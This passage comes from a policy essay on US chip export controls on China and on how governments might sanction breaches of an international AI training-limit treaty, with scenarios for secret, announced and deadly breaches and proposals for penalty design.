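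Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law. He also disclosed that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows senators of both parties directing their moral anger mainly at an American company. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, warned against putting profit before national security, and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of doing so. Their complaint about China was the practical one that it must not get the chips.

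Scott backed the chip measures for the first time that day, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval that their supporters needed to put them in the defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes what they would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips and would restrict remote access to chips in overseas data centres.
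- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sold abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment and give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls.

Darrell West of Brookings said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would find this measure hard to veto because he wants the defence money. A year earlier, Nvidia successfully lobbied, with White House support, to keep a similar measure out of the defence bill. Organised business can evidently delay restrictions and soften them. ASML also won a concession on the MATCH Act, which would now let it service restricted machines in China with American permission instead of banning such servicing outright.

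These disputes concern fairly small losses. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in China in its latest quarter from less advanced chips, according to Faisal. Losing all of that income for a year would cost less than $30 per American, and the actual national loss would be smaller because Nvidia could sell more to other customers. So the chip controls are better evidence about lobbying than about whether a government would accept serious damage to enforce a treaty.

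Other companies would also stand to lose from a wider break with China's AI industry. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples of American firms that use Chinese AI models. A report published on 20 November by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China finds that American firms choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. Replacing one can take months. If Washington banned the models to punish a breach, their users would have good reason to lobby for exemptions.

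Most Americans support limits on chip sales to China, at least when the question doesn't mention a cost. In a survey published for the Reagan National Defense Forum, 57 per cent favoured strict limits on selling China the most advanced AI chips and 36 per cent opposed them. Asked about priorities, 64 per cent put preventing a Chinese military advantage first, and 24 per cent preferred to let American firms sell abroad (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026). These results show support for denying China the chips, but they don't show that people would pay to punish a broken promise. Musgrave's participants would accept no loss to sanction China, even over Taiwan.

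### Three ways to break the agreement

How governments responded to a breach would depend heavily on who knew about it. The table gives predictions for three hypothetical breaches, inferred from how governments have used other sanctions. The predictions assume that the United States is the main country imposing sanctions and that the violator still needs foreign chips.

| | Secret training run | Openly announced breach | Breach followed by visible deaths |
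|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows | Intelligence services and a few leaders | All governments, and voters who follow the news | All governments and most voters |
| Who acts | The executive, quietly | The executive, then Congress | The executive and Congress, quickly |
| Main motives | Denial | Denial and reputation | Retribution, condemnation and votes |
| Severity | Limited to chips and related technology | Chips, finance and perhaps some trade | Highest, especially for leaders and companies |
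| Duration | Until the project stops or another interest takes priority | Until the violator complies, with growing exemptions | Years in law, though enforcement may weaken |

### A secret training run

Suppose American intelligence discovers a banned training run in a hidden data centre. Voters can't reward a response to something they have never heard of, and a public condemnation would reveal what the spies know. Legislators outside a small group would not know there was anything to punish. A leader could still want retribution, but would probably have to inflict it covertly.

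Denial works even when it is secret. Officials who decide chip licences case by case can refuse or delay one without giving the real reason, much as China has blamed a border closure on technical problems. A few blocked shipments would do the government little political harm at home, because they would not attract much attention.

Doubt about the intelligence would also limit the response. If stopping all chip sales is worth 12 when the breach is real, but the intelligence services are only 60 per cent sure, the expected value is 0.6 × 12 = 7.2, which is less than the 9.5 needed in the example. A leader might then choose a cheaper measure or ask for an inspection. If the suspect refused to admit inspectors, it would be openly breaking the treaty, and the leader could show other governments evidence of a breach.

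Quiet sanctions are easy to impose but also easy to abandon. According to the Congressional Research Service, American officials reportedly held back export controls on China during tariff talks in 2025. If few people knew about a breach, few could object when the government traded away the punishment.

### An openly announced breach

A government that announces it will exceed the training limit might present this as a withdrawal, since MIRI's draft allows members to leave in an orderly way. Other countries would then disagree about whether the government had done anything wrong.

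If one member broke the agreement, the others would be watching, and some would be considering breaking it too. The reputation motive should be strongest here, because Peterson's results suggest that later targets notice when a sender backs down. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo find that reputations mostly concern a single issue, which suggests that a record of punishing invaders would not help much. Governments would need to build a reputation for enforcing AI limits in particular.

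The value of a reputation for punishing breaches would depend on whether there would be later breaches to deter. Suppose two other countries are tempted to breach the agreement, each breach would harm the sender by 100, and punishing the first breach makes each later one 10 percentage points less likely. The reputation is worth 2 × 0.1 × 100 = 20. But suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the first breach produces superintelligence, after which deterring anyone else would be pointless. The reputation's value then falls to 10, barely more than the 9.5 needed. The more decisive a government thinks a single breach could be, the more it should care about stopping that breach and the less about its reputation.

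The severity of sanctions is hardest to predict, because a government trying to build a reputation would accept a larger loss than most voters want. It would probably stop chip sales first, since this costs the sender little and also deprives the target of chips. Broader trade sanctions would send a stronger signal, but a leader would have to be willing to impose them without much public support.

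China is a special case because the United States already withholds its best chips from it. Stopping sales that have mostly stopped would cost neither side much, so it would be a weak punishment and a weak signal. A treaty could restore some of this leverage. Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to attract members. A violator could then lose that access.

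How long sanctions lasted would depend on exemptions. Chipmakers and firms using the violator's AI would ask for exemptions from the start, and the record since 2022 suggests they would get some.

### A breach followed by deaths

If a breach led to deaths, for instance because an AI system trained beyond the limit took part in an attack on hospitals, it would quickly become a moral and electoral issue. Voters would want a response, and legislators could compete to propose the toughest one. Retribution and condemnation would be strong motives for sanctions, even if sanctions could not undo the harm.

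Sanctions would probably be most severe in this case, but anger may fade before the economic costs do, as it seemed to in 2022, when Americans became less willing to put sanctions on Russia ahead of the economy. Arı and Sonmez found that people prefer to punish those responsible, so leaders could satisfy much of the demand for punishment by freezing officials' assets and banning the company that built the system, both of which would cost the sender far less than an embargo.

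Western governments might also judge an adversary's AI disaster more harshly than an ally's, just as they judged the Soviet downing of an airliner in the 1980s more harshly than the American one. This is more likely because experts could disagree about whether the forbidden training had caused the deaths.

Withholding chips after a breach would do less good than withholding them before, because the AI would already exist and its developer might have copied or released it. But a chip cutoff could still limit how many copies the violator ran and slow the training of a successor.

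Even a severe response to deaths might not deter breaches in general. If governments had ignored earlier violations that killed nobody, others could conclude that it is safe to break the limits as long as nothing goes visibly wrong. A treaty meant to prevent a first disaster needs governments to punish breaches before there are any victims.

### Designing the penalty

An automatic trigger could help, because it would require sanctions whether or not voters were angry, but detecting a breach would be difficult. The United States imposed sanctions at once after the 1998 nuclear tests because India and Pakistan announced them, whereas a secret training run would let officials say they were not certain a breach had occurred. A law modelled on the yearly certification in the Pressler Amendment on Pakistan could stop chip exports to any country that the president could not certify as complying.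 That would put the burden of proof on those who wanted to keep selling. A president could still certify a country whose compliance was doubtful, but would have to do so publicly.

A president needs the power to waive sanctions to offer relief to a violator that is ready to comply, but a president who can waive them freely may trade that relief for magnets or money. The 25 per cent charge on H200 chips is an especially bad model for a treaty, because the government imposing the restrictions earns money when sales continue. Congress could keep some control by reviewing each waiver, as the AI Overwatch Act would let it review licences.

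Compensating firms that lose sales would weaken the best-organised opposition to a sanction. The sanction would be more likely to last, and foreign governments would have less reason to expect a retreat. The country as a whole would still bear the loss, so the sanction should still signal its resolve. Covering only lost chip sales would cost a modest amount, but the cost could rise quickly if compensation extended to companies that had built products on the violator's AI. Congress has funded something similar before, a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE in American networks.

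An official public finding of breach would expose a secret violation. Motives for sanctions that depend on an audience would then apply, and Liou's survey suggests that condemnation by an international body raises public support. But the violator may also learn how others caught it. MIRI's draft requires a public statement when a member takes protective action, but its article on disputes doesn't require the council to publish its findings before it calls for sanctions. Publishing an inspection report that leaves out the original intelligence might be a reasonable compromise.

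Joint action matters most for denial, because one remaining supplier can undo it. Denial also has the least equal costs. According to Faisal, ASML expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China, so the Netherlands could lose more from a ban on chipmaking equipment, relative to its size, than the United States would. The MATCH Act deals with this by putting pressure on partners. If they don't adopt matching controls, Washington will apply its own to their companies. That may secure the partners' compliance, but a potential violator would learn little from it about whether they would act on their own.

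Joint action would be hardest to arrange against the United States. Other countries could not stop an American project by refusing to sell it American-designed chips, though Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan could slow it by withholding manufacturing and equipment. They would risk their relationship with a country that several of them depend on for defence, and the United States could use its veto in the Executive Council to block an official inspection that would justify their action.
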